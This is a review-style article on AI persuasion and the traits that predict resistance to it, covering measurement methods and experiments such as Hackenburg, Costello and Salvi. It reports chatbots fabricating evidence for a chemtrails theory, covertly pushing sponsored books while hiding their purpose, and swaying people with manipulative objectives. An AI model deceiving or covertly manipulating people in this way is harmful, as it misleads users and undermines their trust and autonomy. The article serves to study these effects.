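# Which Human Traits and Trainable Habits Predict Resistance to AI Persuasion

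## What resistance means and how it is measured

Resistance to persuasion is a person's tendency to keep a belief, attitude or course of action when somebody tries to change it. Psychologists have studied it for more than seventy years, mostly with speeches, advertisements and written arguments. A separate group of researchers has studied a similar tendency in eyewitnesses who hear misleading accounts of what they saw. In nearly all of this work, the persuader was a person or a fixed text. Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, differ from fixed texts because they can pursue a goal through a conversation and fit each reply to what the person has just said.

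*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes an experiment by the UK's AI Security Institute and others in which more than 42,000 people argued about political topics with 19 different models. Their attitudes shifted by an average of around 10 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. That average could mean that everyone moved by 10 points, or that half moved by 20 and the rest didn't move at all. Anyone trying to find or teach a protection against persuasion needs to know which of these happened.

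Persuasion, broadly, is any attempt to change a belief, attitude or action through communication, honest or not. Simon uses the word more narrowly, for influence by reasons that people can inspect and reject, and contrasts it with manipulation, which works by deceiving them. Resistance describes how people respond to either kind of message. They resist when they change less than others do after the same attempt, whether or not the message was true. A patient who ignores good medical advice is resisting, and so is a customer who ignores a swindler.

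### Attitudes, beliefs and memories

Studies of resistance measure three different outcomes, and evidence about one is easily mistaken for evidence about the others. Attitude change is a shift in what a person favours. In one of the two experiments in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), Americans rated their support for denser housing from 0 to 100, talked to a chatbot instructed to change their view, and rated their support again. That scale has no correct answer, whereas studies of belief in misinformation ask participants to read true and false headlines and judge which are which. A false memory is a recollection of something the person never experienced. *"False Memory" is a linguistic convenience* (Bernstein, Scoboria and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robbery witness who saw a light blue hoodie,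 heard from someone else that it was dark green, and eventually came to believe that it was green.

Attitudes and memories respond to some of the same influences. Nash, Wheeler and Hope point out in *On the persuadability of memory* that credible sources change both more readily, that advance warnings often protect both, and that people who are confident in either are harder to sway. They also distinguish believing that a childhood event happened from recollecting it, which involves a sense of reliving it. Suggestion produces belief alone more often than recollection. A false recollection also requires a source-monitoring error, in which the person misjudges whether a mental image came from perception, imagination or something they heard.

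Need for cognition, the tendency to seek out and enjoy effortful thinking, protects against some memory errors but not others. Leding and Antonio (2019), in *Need for cognition and discrepancy detection in the misinformation effect*, had people view an event and then gave them information about it that contained false details. People high in the trait accepted less of the false information, perhaps because they were more likely to notice that it clashed with what they had seen. In another memory task, people study a list such as *bed, tired, rest, dream, pillow*, and many later recall "sleep", which was not on it. *Need for cognition is related to the rejection (but not the acceptance)* (2013) summarises earlier findings that people high in need for cognition make more errors on this task. Thinking about what the words have in common brings "sleep" to mind. The effect of hard thinking on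 attitudes probably depends on the argument, since close attention exposes a weak case and may well help a strong one.

### Resistance without discernment

A study that uses only false headlines will count someone who disbelieves every headline as highly resistant. In *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023) raise this objection to much misinformation research. They want studies to include true items as well and to measure discernment, which is how well people accept true items and reject false ones. The simplest measure of discernment is average belief in true items minus average belief in false ones. Part of their argument is that true news is far more common than false news, so when an intervention lowers belief in both by the same amount, the beliefs people lose are mostly true.

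Signal detection theory, which researchers first used to study perception, separates the two things more exactly. Let H be the share of false headlines that a person calls false, and F the share of true headlines that the person calls false. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve: 50% becomes 0, larger shares become positive numbers and smaller shares negative ones. Then

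d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The index d′ measures discernment, and it is zero for a person who calls true and false headlines "false" equally often. The index c measures response bias, a general leaning towards one answer whatever the item. With H and F as defined here, a positive c means reluctance to say "false" and a negative c means readiness to say it. (Batailler, Brannon and colleagues, in *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*, treat real headlines called real as the hits, which reverses the sign of c and leaves d′ unchanged.)

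Suppose now that a training course raises H from 60% to 75%, and F from 20% to 35%.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| False headlines called false (H) | 60% | 75% |
| True headlines called false (F) | 20% | 35% |
| z(H) | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| z(F) | −0.84 | −0.39 |
| d′ | 1.09 | 1.06 |
| c | 0.29 | −0.14 |

A study that used only false headlines would show a gain in accuracy of 15 percentage points. But d′ has barely changed and c has changed sign, so people have become more suspicious but no better at telling true headlines from false ones. Given 100 false and 100 true headlines, they would judge 140 correctly both before and after the course. If nine in ten headlines were true, their accuracy would drop from 78% to 66%.

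This pattern may occur in real programmes. Researchers disagree, for instance, about inoculation, which is training on weakened examples of manipulation together with their refutation. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham found that two inoculation games only made people say "false" more often. But *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026) found better discrimination and no added bias across 33 experiments.

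Untrained people can also be cautious without being accurate. *A Signal-Detection Framework for Misinformation Interventions*, by Gawronski, Nahon and Ng, describes a study in which Americans were much more reluctant to share political items than to judge them true, yet did no better than chance at choosing true items to share over false ones. The paper also measures myside bias, the difference in c between items that go against a person's beliefs and items that fit them. This bias matters in chatbot experiments such as Orchinik and Rand's, where the models argued against each participant's starting position unless it was near the middle. A strong partisan who rejects everything from the other side and accepts everything from their own would look well protected in such a test.

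### How researchers identify a predictor

A moderator is a characteristic of a person or situation that makes the effect of a message larger or smaller. To find out whether a trait is one, researchers measure the trait, assign people at random either to receive the message or to join a control group that does not, and then compare the effect of the message in people with more and less of the trait. Statisticians call this difference between two differences an interaction. Here are some invented figures for average support for a policy, on a scale from 0 to 100, at the end of such an experiment:

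| | Control group | Message group | Effect of message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reflective people | 50 | 60 | 10 |
| More reflective people | 58 | 64 | 6 |

The more reflective people are more resistant, because the message raises their support by 6 points and the others' by 10. A researcher who looked only at the message group would conclude the opposite, since the reflective people in it end up with higher support (64 against 60). But the control group shows that reflective people supported the policy more even without the message.

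A study that measures people's opinions before and after a message still needs a control group, because answers change on their own. Extreme answers are partly due to chance, and on a second asking they tend to move back towards the average, which is called regression to the mean. *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score* (Clifton and Clifton, 2019) shows that change always correlates with the starting score, usually negatively. If the two measurements have the same spread and correlate at r, the correlation between starting score and change is −√((1 − r)/2), or about −0.32 when r is 0.8. On a scale with an average of 50, the same r implies that people who first mark 90 will mark 82 on average the next time, and people who first mark 60 will mark 58. If a chatbot argued against both groups in between and had no effect, it would still appear to have moved the first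 group by 8 points and the second by 2. So if reflective people happen to hold milder opinions, they will look more resistant for that reason alone.

In *A Persuadable Type?*, Nai, Schemeil and Valli (2023) gave 1,199 Americans arguments against their own stated opinions and related personality traits to the change that followed. They had no control group that answered twice without seeing an argument, so random changes in people's answers could be mistaken for persuasion. They also excluded the 8 to 9% of respondents who moved away from the argument. Random drift goes in both directions, so excluding one direction makes the remaining drift look like persuasion. The traits they identified may be real predictors, but this design cannot establish that. Orchinik and Rand acknowledge a similar problem in their own before-and-after scores, but their main comparison avoids it because they randomly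 assigned people to see or not see a warning about AI persuasion and compared the two groups.

Ceiling effects are harder to remove. A person who starts at 95 on a 100-point scale can rise by only 5 points, however good the argument, so any trait that is common among people who already agree will appear to predict resistance. A control group does not help, because the lack of room on the scale produces a real interaction between the trait and the treatment. Researchers have to compare people who started from similar positions, or recruit people who have room to move.

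A related mistake is to select participants by something that happened after random assignment. *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks* (2026) discusses an experiment in which people received tips on media literacy and then answered comprehension questions about them. Restricting the analysis to those who passed may bias the result, because they are probably the more attentive people, while the control group still includes its inattentive ones.

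An interaction half the size of the average effect takes 16 times as many people to detect with the same power, as Gelman (2023) shows in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*. In the invented example above, the message's average effect is 8 points and the interaction is 4. With N people spread evenly over the four cells, and a standard deviation of σ within each, the standard error is 2σ/√N for the average effect and 4σ/√N for the interaction. The interaction is half as large and its standard error is twice as large, so its ratio of effect to standard error is a quarter of the average effect's. Because precision grows with the square root of N, matching that ratio takes 4² = 16 times as many people. If σ is 25 points, an 80% chance of detecting the average effect takes about 306 people, and the same chance of detecting the interaction takes about 4,900.

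A team that stops at 306 participants has about a 10% chance of detecting the interaction. If the result does reach significance, the estimate will on average be more than three times the true size. The factor of 16 assumes an interaction half the size of the average effect. Detecting the influence of a trait that abolished the effect in half the population would take no more people than detecting the average effect itself, but few traits are likely to be so powerful. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* examined 159 studies from influential psychology journals and found that the median chance of detecting an interaction of typical size was 18%.

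If an experiment with a few hundred participants finds that a trait made no difference to persuasion by AI, that is weak evidence that the trait does not matter. An isolated positive finding also deserves some suspicion, and more if it rests on a shortcut. Researchers sometimes test the message separately in two groups, find a significant effect in only one, and conclude that the trait moderates persuasion. But two effects can fall on either side of the significance threshold while hardly differing. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, lists this shortcut among the reasons why so many undersized studies of interactions have seemed to work.

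### Traits and taught habits

A trait can predict resistance without causing it. Researchers can randomize who receives a message but not who is reflective, and reflective people may also know more or care more about politics, so any of these could explain their resistance. To show that a habit produces resistance, researchers have to teach it to people chosen at random and compare them with people who were not taught it.

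Telling people to think deeply may not have the effects that the trait would suggest. *Need for cognition and false memory* (2015) describes an experiment in which participants were told to process half of the word lists mentioned earlier deeply and half shallowly. Deep processing produced more false memories in people both high and low in need for cognition, so the instruction had its own effect, which in this case was harmful.

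Earlier experiments had found that people who distrust AI are less persuaded by talking to it. This is partly why Orchinik and Rand tested a short warning that chatbots can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning cut attitude change by roughly half, while general trust in generative AI fell by less than one point on a 100-point scale, which was not a significant change. It seems that people can gain some of the resistance seen in distrustful people without becoming much more distrustful themselves.

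Any protective trait or habit therefore raises two questions. The first is whether researchers have tested it directly, by measuring it in people conversing with an AI that was trying to influence them. Success against leaflets or human speakers is a reason to expect success against a chatbot, but not proof, because a chatbot can reply to the objection that led someone to reject a leaflet. The second is whether the protection improves discernment or only resistance. A conversational study can test this by assigning some people to an AI that argues honestly for something true and others to an AI that misleads them. If the protection improves discernment, it will reduce the misleading AI's influence more than the honest one's.

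Orchinik and Rand tested their warning on 3,208 people who talked with GPT-4.1 or Grok 4.5. The models argued an assigned side of contested political questions, and the study did not test discernment. It is unknown whether the same warning would lead people to discount a chatbot that was correctly explaining why a conspiracy theory is false.

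## How a conversational AI persuades, and what adapting to the person adds

A persuasive chatbot follows a system prompt, which is instructions that its operator writes and users normally never see. In an experiment, the prompt gives the position to argue for and often a strategy, such as offering facts and evidence. The person then states a view, and the model writes a reply that follows the instructions and responds to what the person said. It bases each later reply on the whole conversation so far, so an objection made in the second turn can shape every reply after it.

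*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who was 49% confident that the government was spreading "chemtrails", chemicals supposedly released from aircraft, to control people's behaviour. GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to argue for the theory, endorsed it and supplied invented evidence. The participant began to write about standing up to people in power, and their confidence rose to 99%. In a second conversation, GPT-4o corrected the false claims, and their confidence fell to 10%. Few people change their minds this much. In a similar experiment by the same team, 7% of participants became at least 40 points more confident in a conspiracy theory.

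### Three kinds of adaptation

"Adaptive" can mean that a chatbot answers what the person says, uses personal data supplied in advance, or learns about the person over many conversations. Researchers have studied some of these much more than others.

In every conversational experiment the chatbot answers the participant, but few experiments show how much this adds. The best comparison is in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), the AI Security Institute study that Simon describes. It involved 76,977 people in Britain, 19 models and 707 political issues. Some participants only read a 200-word persuasive message. GPT-4.5's message moved opinions by 6.9 points on a 100-point scale, and a conversation with it moved them by about 10.5. For GPT-4o the gap was 2.9 points. So conversation persuades more than a short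 text, but the chatbot's answers may not be the whole reason. People probably also read much more in a conversation, and the study didn't compare it with an essay of equal length.

Researchers have also tested many times whether personal data makes AI more persuasive, though often with fixed texts rather than conversations. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, for example, ChatGPT used each person's scores on a personality test to write them individual advertisements for a weekend in Rome and for Nike trainers. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies that compared AI with human persuaders, and only one of them gave the AI personal data.

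Almost nobody has studied a persuader that learns about a person over weeks or months. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations could learn which arguments someone accepts and build trust with them. The large experiments so far have measured the effects of a single conversation or shopping session.

### Information as the main lever

Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned the models to one of eight strategies. Several came from research on human persuaders: telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values, and drawing out the listener's views before arguing, which campaigners call deep canvassing. Telling the models to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than the bare instruction. Across the strategies, each additional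 checkable claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion.

Post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text, also made a large difference. The researchers used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a "reward model", a second model that predicts how far a reply will shift the person's opinion. At each turn the chatbot produced at least 12 possible replies, and the person saw only the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points to the persuasiveness of open models, up from 7.3, and made a small open model about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained much less, about 0.6 points. The developers' own post-training matters too. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, which was probably the same size. The researchers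 estimated that training a model with 100 times as much computing power would add only 3.2 points.

The same changes tended to make the models less accurate. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, according to an automated check that agreed well with professional fact-checkers. Instructing the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information lowered its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. The errors may be a by-product of making so many claims, because conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. Telling one model to fabricate information did not make it more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

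The most effective combination of model, training and instructions moved opinions by an estimated 15.9 points, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. These conversations contained an average of 22.5 checkable claims, 30% of which were inaccurate.

### What personal data add

Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of using personal data. They put the person's opinion and reasons into the prompt, trained models on conversations paired with this information, and gave it to the reward model that chose replies. The last two methods also used details such as age, gender and party. On average, personalization added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points, an increase of about 5%, and no method added more than 1 point.

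In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) seemed to find a much larger effect. They had 900 people debate a randomly chosen topic for ten minutes, on an assigned side, against either another person or GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. With this information, GPT-4 had 81% higher odds than a human opponent of increasing the participant's agreement with its side. Without it, GPT-4's odds were 22% higher, a difference that could easily have been chance.

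These figures compare GPT-4 with human debaters. Measuring what the personal data added requires comparing GPT-4 with and without that data. The original article reported that this difference was also significant, but the *Author Correction* by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) identified a calculation error. By the corrected estimate, the data raised the odds by 49%, with a confidence interval from a 3% decrease to a 128% increase (P = 0.07).

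So the two studies may not conflict. Each of the two GPT-4 conditions contained only 150 debates, and the result is compatible with a benefit as small as the one in the larger study. If the benefit in the debates was bigger, the format could explain it. Salvi and colleagues limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage and told it not to address its opponent directly unless the opponent did so first. Adapting to the listener should help more when a model can make only a few points, because a model that makes 25 will probably include something that appeals to the listener anyway.

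An ordinary chatbot also learns much of what a profile would contain as people talk to it. Some of the personal data in the larger study were people's opinions and reasons, which they would probably have mentioned while arguing. Tailoring can also help only if different people respond to different arguments, and the small average gain suggests that, on political issues, they mostly respond to the same ones.

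### AI against expert persuaders

Hölbling and colleagues found that AI and human persuaders were almost equally persuasive on average (a standardized difference of 0.02). Their search ended in May 2025, and 7 of the 12 comparisons they combined used a single written message, in several cases from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Newer models in live conversation have done much better.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 6,923 people had 18,978 text conversations without being told whether their partner was human. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how many points each group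 shifted opinion, relative to a control group that chatted with an AI about something non-political.

| Persuader | Shift in opinion |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Champion debaters | 8.3 |
| Champion debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

During coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and looked up what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. They then made about 50% more claims, but any gain in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. No individual human reliably did better than the AI.

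The AI lost its advantage and was exactly as persuasive as the coached debaters when the researchers made it write replies of similar length with similar delays. Normally it replied in less than a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. The restrictions reduced the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from 37 to about 12. The experiment changed length and speed together, so it is unclear how much each contributed. But the number of claims also predicted persuasion among human persuaders, and once the researchers adjusted for it, little or no difference between AI and humans remained.

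People barely noticed the inaccuracy. The share of a partner's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with people's feeling that the partner had lied or made things up. False claims were also associated with as much persuasion as true ones.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

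### From opinions to actions

People can change their opinion in a survey without having to act on it, so Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues asked 14,779 people in Britain to sign real petitions with their own names and email addresses (*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, 2026). The petitions covered subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

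The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. In the second experiment, the information strategy was among the best at raising support for a petition but the worst of eight at getting people to sign it (16.2 points, against 23.7 for a combination of all the strategies). Opinions shifted mainly among people who did not already support the cause, while signing rose mainly among people who did. Someone can therefore keep the same opinion and still be persuaded to act. With only 15 versions in one experiment and 8 in the other, the analysis could have missed a modest link between changing opinions and getting signatures, but a strong link is unlikely.

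AI also beat professionals at raising money. In the last of the experiments against experts, people talked with either Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for years, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The AI increased donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

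Shopping differs from politics because people often have no firm preference to defend. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a real catalogue, and secretly designated a fifth of the titles as sponsored. With an ordinary search engine that put sponsored books first, 22.4% of people chose one, about what would be expected by chance. The share was only slightly higher, at 26.8%, with a chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally. It rose to 61.2% when the chatbot was instructed to persuade.

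Telling people that the chatbot would promote some books, and labelling those books "Sponsored", lowered the share who chose a sponsored book to 55.5%, but the reduction was not reliable. Only 22% of the people who talked to the unlabelled persuasive chatbot noticed any bias. When the models had instructions to hide their purpose, 15% noticed bias, and 40.7% still chose a sponsored book.

The models praised the sponsored books, but warnings about the other books and flat descriptions of them best predicted customers' choices. Descriptions tailored to the customer also predicted choices, which suggests that personalization may matter more for taste than for politics. However, the models chose their tactics in response to each customer, so some customers may have both invited more tailoring and been easier to sway.

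An AI does not seem to need expert instructions to sway people. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, 2025) reports an experiment with 233 people who faced financial and emotional decisions. An AI given a simple manipulative objective swayed them about as well as one given established psychological tactics.

### Arguing for true and false conclusions

If people could tell good arguments from bad ones during a conversation, it should be easier for a chatbot to talk them out of a false belief than into one. Costello and colleagues tested this with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the AI argued either for or against it. Nine in ten of the theories were false.

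In the first experiment, GPT-4o with its safeguards removed raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. Standard GPT-4o did about the same. On average, then, people didn't resist either side or discern between them. They also rated the AI that promoted the theory as more informative, and their trust in AI rose more after talking to it. The one sign of an advantage for truth was that 16% of people moved 40 points or more when the AI argued against a theory, while 7% moved that far when it argued for one.

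With an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments, GPT-4o raised belief in the theories by only 4.6 points when assigned to promote them, but still lowered it by 11 points when assigned to argue against them. In 15% of the conversations where it was assigned to promote a theory, it didn't, and often argued against the theory instead. Even when it did promote the theory, it was less persuasive than without the instruction. It could still mislead people somewhat by choosing true facts that suggested the wrong conclusion and leaving out the context.

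Later models differ widely. When not told to be accurate, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly ignored its instructions and argued against the theories, which lowered belief by 14 points.

False beliefs acquired in this way were easy to reverse. In the first experiment, the researchers told people that the AI had misled them, and another conversation corrected each false claim. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. But the correction came immediately, from someone who knew exactly which claims were false, and people outside an experiment may never receive one.

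People were also more careful about what they would say in public. The proportion willing to share a post supporting a theory fell by 24 percentage points after the AI argued against the theory. When the AI argued for a theory, the proportion rose by at most 9 points, depending on the model, and none of these increases was statistically significant.

### Influence outside the laboratory

All these figures come from paid participants. In the preprint of the levers study, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) describe people's attention as the critical bottleneck, because long conversations full of information persuade best but people may not want to have them. The conversations with expert and AI persuaders lasted a median of 14 minutes, a long time for a political argument with a stranger. If such a conversation moves people by 13 points but only one person in a hundred has it, average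 opinion in the population shifts by 0.13 points, and most of that would fade within a year. The real actions in these studies were also small: signing a petition takes only a minute, and the largest donation to Save the Children was £1.

There are several replies to this objection. Participants in the study of 19 models could have left after two turns for the same basic pay, but stayed for seven on average. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, some of them about politics, and campaigns reportedly use AI to exchange text messages with voters. A company that sells through a shopping assistant already has its customers' attention, because they start the conversation. An effect that fades after one conversation might last if people had many, but nobody has tested this.

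The critics are probably right that we can learn little about elections from these experiments, because an election result depends mainly on how many people have such conversations and how many also hear the other side. But that objection is about reach, and it gives much less reason to think that a person who has the conversation will resist persuasion. For anyone asking what protects that person, the laboratory figures are a reasonable guide, at least to the first hours after a conversation on a subject the person cares about only moderately.

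### Which defences should come under strain

The experiments suggest where people's defences are most likely to fail, although few measured those defences directly. Careful thought takes time, and a 14-minute conversation with 37 checkable claims leaves about 23 seconds for each, including typing. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid replies may leave people little chance to argue back. Knowledge should help people spot false claims, and the AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points against 7.0). But people need to know what was left out to recognise a misleading selection of true facts. Checking the claims elsewhere may not reveal the omission, because each claim may pass the check even when the conclusion is wrong.

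A chatbot can answer objections, which should weaken rehearsed counterarguments more than other defenses, because someone who has prepared one good objection may not have a second. Awareness of persuasive intent can only protect people who notice the intent, and most shoppers did not. Even those who knew of it were not clearly better protected.

After reading dozens of claims, some true and some false, a person may also remember a claim but forget that it came from a chatbot arguing for a position. Firm opinions offer less protection against requests for action, since the petition experiments had the most effect on people who already agreed. Giving the chatbot personal data seems to weaken these defences little further in a single political conversation. A chatbot that remembers someone for months might wear down their distrust, but no experiment has lasted long enough to show it.

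## Careful thinking: need for cognition, reflection and open-mindedness

Chatbots persuade mostly by giving people information, and some people think about information harder than others. Psychologists measure this in several ways. One is a questionnaire on need for cognition, the enjoyment of effortful thinking. It asks people how far they agree with statements such as "Thinking is not my idea of fun", where agreement lowers the score. According to *The Very Efficient Assessment of Need for Cognition*, the psychologists John Cacioppo and Richard Petty wrote 45 statements and kept the 34 that separated university lecturers from assembly-line workers. A later 18-statement version gives almost the same scores. The questionnaire measures how much people say they like thinking, not how well they do it.

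Researchers measure cognitive reflection, the tendency to check a tempting first answer, with trick problems. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the task is to find the ball's price. The answer that comes to mind is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. A low score may partly reflect poor arithmetic, so Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, added four problems that need no calculation.

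Actively open-minded thinking is the disposition to look for evidence against one's own view and to weigh it fairly. Its questionnaire includes statements such as "People should always take into consideration evidence that goes against their opinions". Someone may agree with that statement but seldom act on it. People can also enjoy thinking without being good at it, or solve trick problems easily and never question their own politics.

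### When thinking helps the persuader

Thinking hard about a message does not always protect people from it. In the elaboration likelihood model, which Petty and Cacioppo developed in the 1980s, people change their minds by two routes. If they are motivated and able to think about a message, they consider its arguments. They move towards the message if their own thoughts about it are mostly approving, and stay where they were or move away from it if their thoughts are mostly critical. If they lack the motivation or the ability, they rely on cues such as the speaker's expertise. People who think more should therefore be moved more by strong arguments and less by weak ones.

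In the classic experiment reported in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981), students heard a case for making final-year students pass a comprehensive exam. Some believed the exam might start the following year, and others believed it was ten years away. Students who thought they might have to take it responded mainly to the quality of the arguments, while the others responded mainly to whether the case came from an expert commission or a high-school class.

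Cacioppo, Petty and Morris reported in 1983 that argument quality also mattered more to people high in need for cognition. *Many Labs 3* (Ebersole and colleagues, 2016), a large replication project, did not find this effect. Luttrell, Petty and Xu (2017) replicated it, but only under conditions closer to those of the original experiment.

Researchers in this field call an argument strong if people who think about it in a trial run react mostly with approval, whether or not it is true. An argument built on an invented statistic can pass that test, and careful thinkers will reject it only if they know, or can work out, that the statistic is wrong. People who pay little attention to a chatbot's reasons can still be persuaded by it. Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* that language models can persuade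 by both routes. They give reasons and counterarguments to people who want them, and people who don't may mistake their fluency and confident tone for expertise.

William McGuire, who also devised inoculation, had earlier given a different reason why able people might be easy to persuade. A message can change someone's mind only if the person takes it in and then yields to it:

P(change) = P(taking the message in) × P(yielding to it)

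The second probability applies to people who have taken the message in. Ability raises the first probability because able people follow a complicated argument more easily. It lowers the second because they see more of the argument's faults. In the invented example below, people of middling ability change their views most. The last column shows the results if a chatbot explained itself so well that everybody had a 90% chance of taking the message in.

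| Ability | Takes it in | Yields to it | Changes | Changes if 90% take it in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Middling | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| High | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

A speech or leaflet cannot persuade people who don't understand it, and this protects the less able. A chatbot can rephrase a point until the listener follows it. If McGuire was right, conversation should remove that accidental protection and make careful thinkers look more resistant by comparison, even though they are no better protected than before. This is an inference from McGuire's formula, which has had mixed support. When Rhodes and Wood combined earlier experiments in 1992, less intelligent people were easier to influence than more intelligent ones, but people with moderate self-esteem were easier to influence than those with low or high self-esteem.

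### Reflection and false news

The best-known evidence that careful thought protects people comes from research on news headlines. In *Lazy, not biased* (2019), Gordon Pennycook and David Rand gave 3,446 participants the cognitive reflection test and asked them to judge true and false headlines. Those with higher scores were better at telling the two apart, even when a false headline suited their politics. Pennycook and Rand concluded that people believe false news mainly because they don't stop to think.

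*Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024) pooled the raw answers from 31 American experiments of this kind, in which 11,561 people made 256,337 judgments. On average, people judged 68% of headlines correctly. It fitted one signal detection model to all the data, with discernment and response bias as separate outcomes. Average discernment was 1.19, and people who scored higher on the reflection test, a measure of analytical thinking, had better discernment (coefficient 0.66, 95% credible interval 0.52 to 0.81). Formal education had no credible effect on discernment, so the test measures something other than years of schooling.

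Reflective people also leaned towards calling headlines false, with a coefficient of −0.19 on response bias. Their 0.66 advantage in discernment is split evenly between true and false headlines, and this leaning adds to the half for false headlines and subtracts from the half for true ones. On the z scale, they therefore gain about 0.52 (0.33 + 0.19) on false headlines but only 0.14 (0.33 − 0.19) on true ones. They are better at judging both kinds, but a test with only false headlines would greatly overstate their discernment.

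Open-mindedness has a similar association with discernment. Hubeny and colleagues had 274 Americans judge political headlines and 222 people, most of them British, judge statements about COVID-19 vaccines. Discernment correlated with cognitive reflection at 0.30 for the headlines and 0.32 for the vaccine statements, and with actively open-minded thinking at 0.28 and 0.37. Each trait accounts for about a tenth of the differences in discernment between people. The two traits probably account for much of the same variation, because a statistical model with one general factor, which the researchers call reflective open-mindedness, explained most of both associations.

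The evidence for need for cognition is weaker. *Emotional responses and engagement with misinformation in adolescents* summarises studies in which its association with susceptibility was small or inconsistent after researchers controlled for general cognitive ability. The ability to think well may matter more than the enjoyment of thinking, at least for short headlines.

It is also unclear why the reflection test predicts discernment. Sultan and colleagues suggest that high scorers may put in more effort, resist a habit of believing what they read, use better rules of thumb, or remember which sources are reliable. Someone talking to a chatbot could still put in more effort, but remembering reliable sources would help much less, since a chatbot's claims often come without a source.

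### Reasoning towards a preferred conclusion

Some researchers think people who reason well use that skill to defend what they already believe. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2013), Dan Kahan and colleagues showed 1,111 Americans a table of results in which the most tempting interpretation was wrong. When the table was about a skin cream, people who were good with numbers were more likely to interpret it correctly. When the same numbers were about gun control, being good with numbers helped mainly if the correct interpretation suited people's politics, so political disagreement about what the table showed was greatest among the most numerate.

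The pooled headline data give this view some support. People were more inclined to call a headline true if it matched their politics (a coefficient of 0.29 on response bias), and Sultan and colleagues found that this effect was stronger in more analytical people (an interaction of 0.16, interval 0.09 to 0.24). They advise caution because the interaction is small and several large studies have failed to find it. According to *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, one of those studies was the signal detection study by Batailler and colleagues.

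Hubeny and colleagues did not find that thoughtful people were reliably more or less partisan. Neither open-mindedness nor reflection was associated with less myside bias, measured as the gap between how people treat welcome and unwelcome claims. The result for open-mindedness was surprising because psychologists conceived of that trait as the antidote to this bias. *Susceptibility to digital health misinformation*, a 2026 review, concludes that myside bias predicts who believes false health claims better than numeracy or cognitive reflection does.

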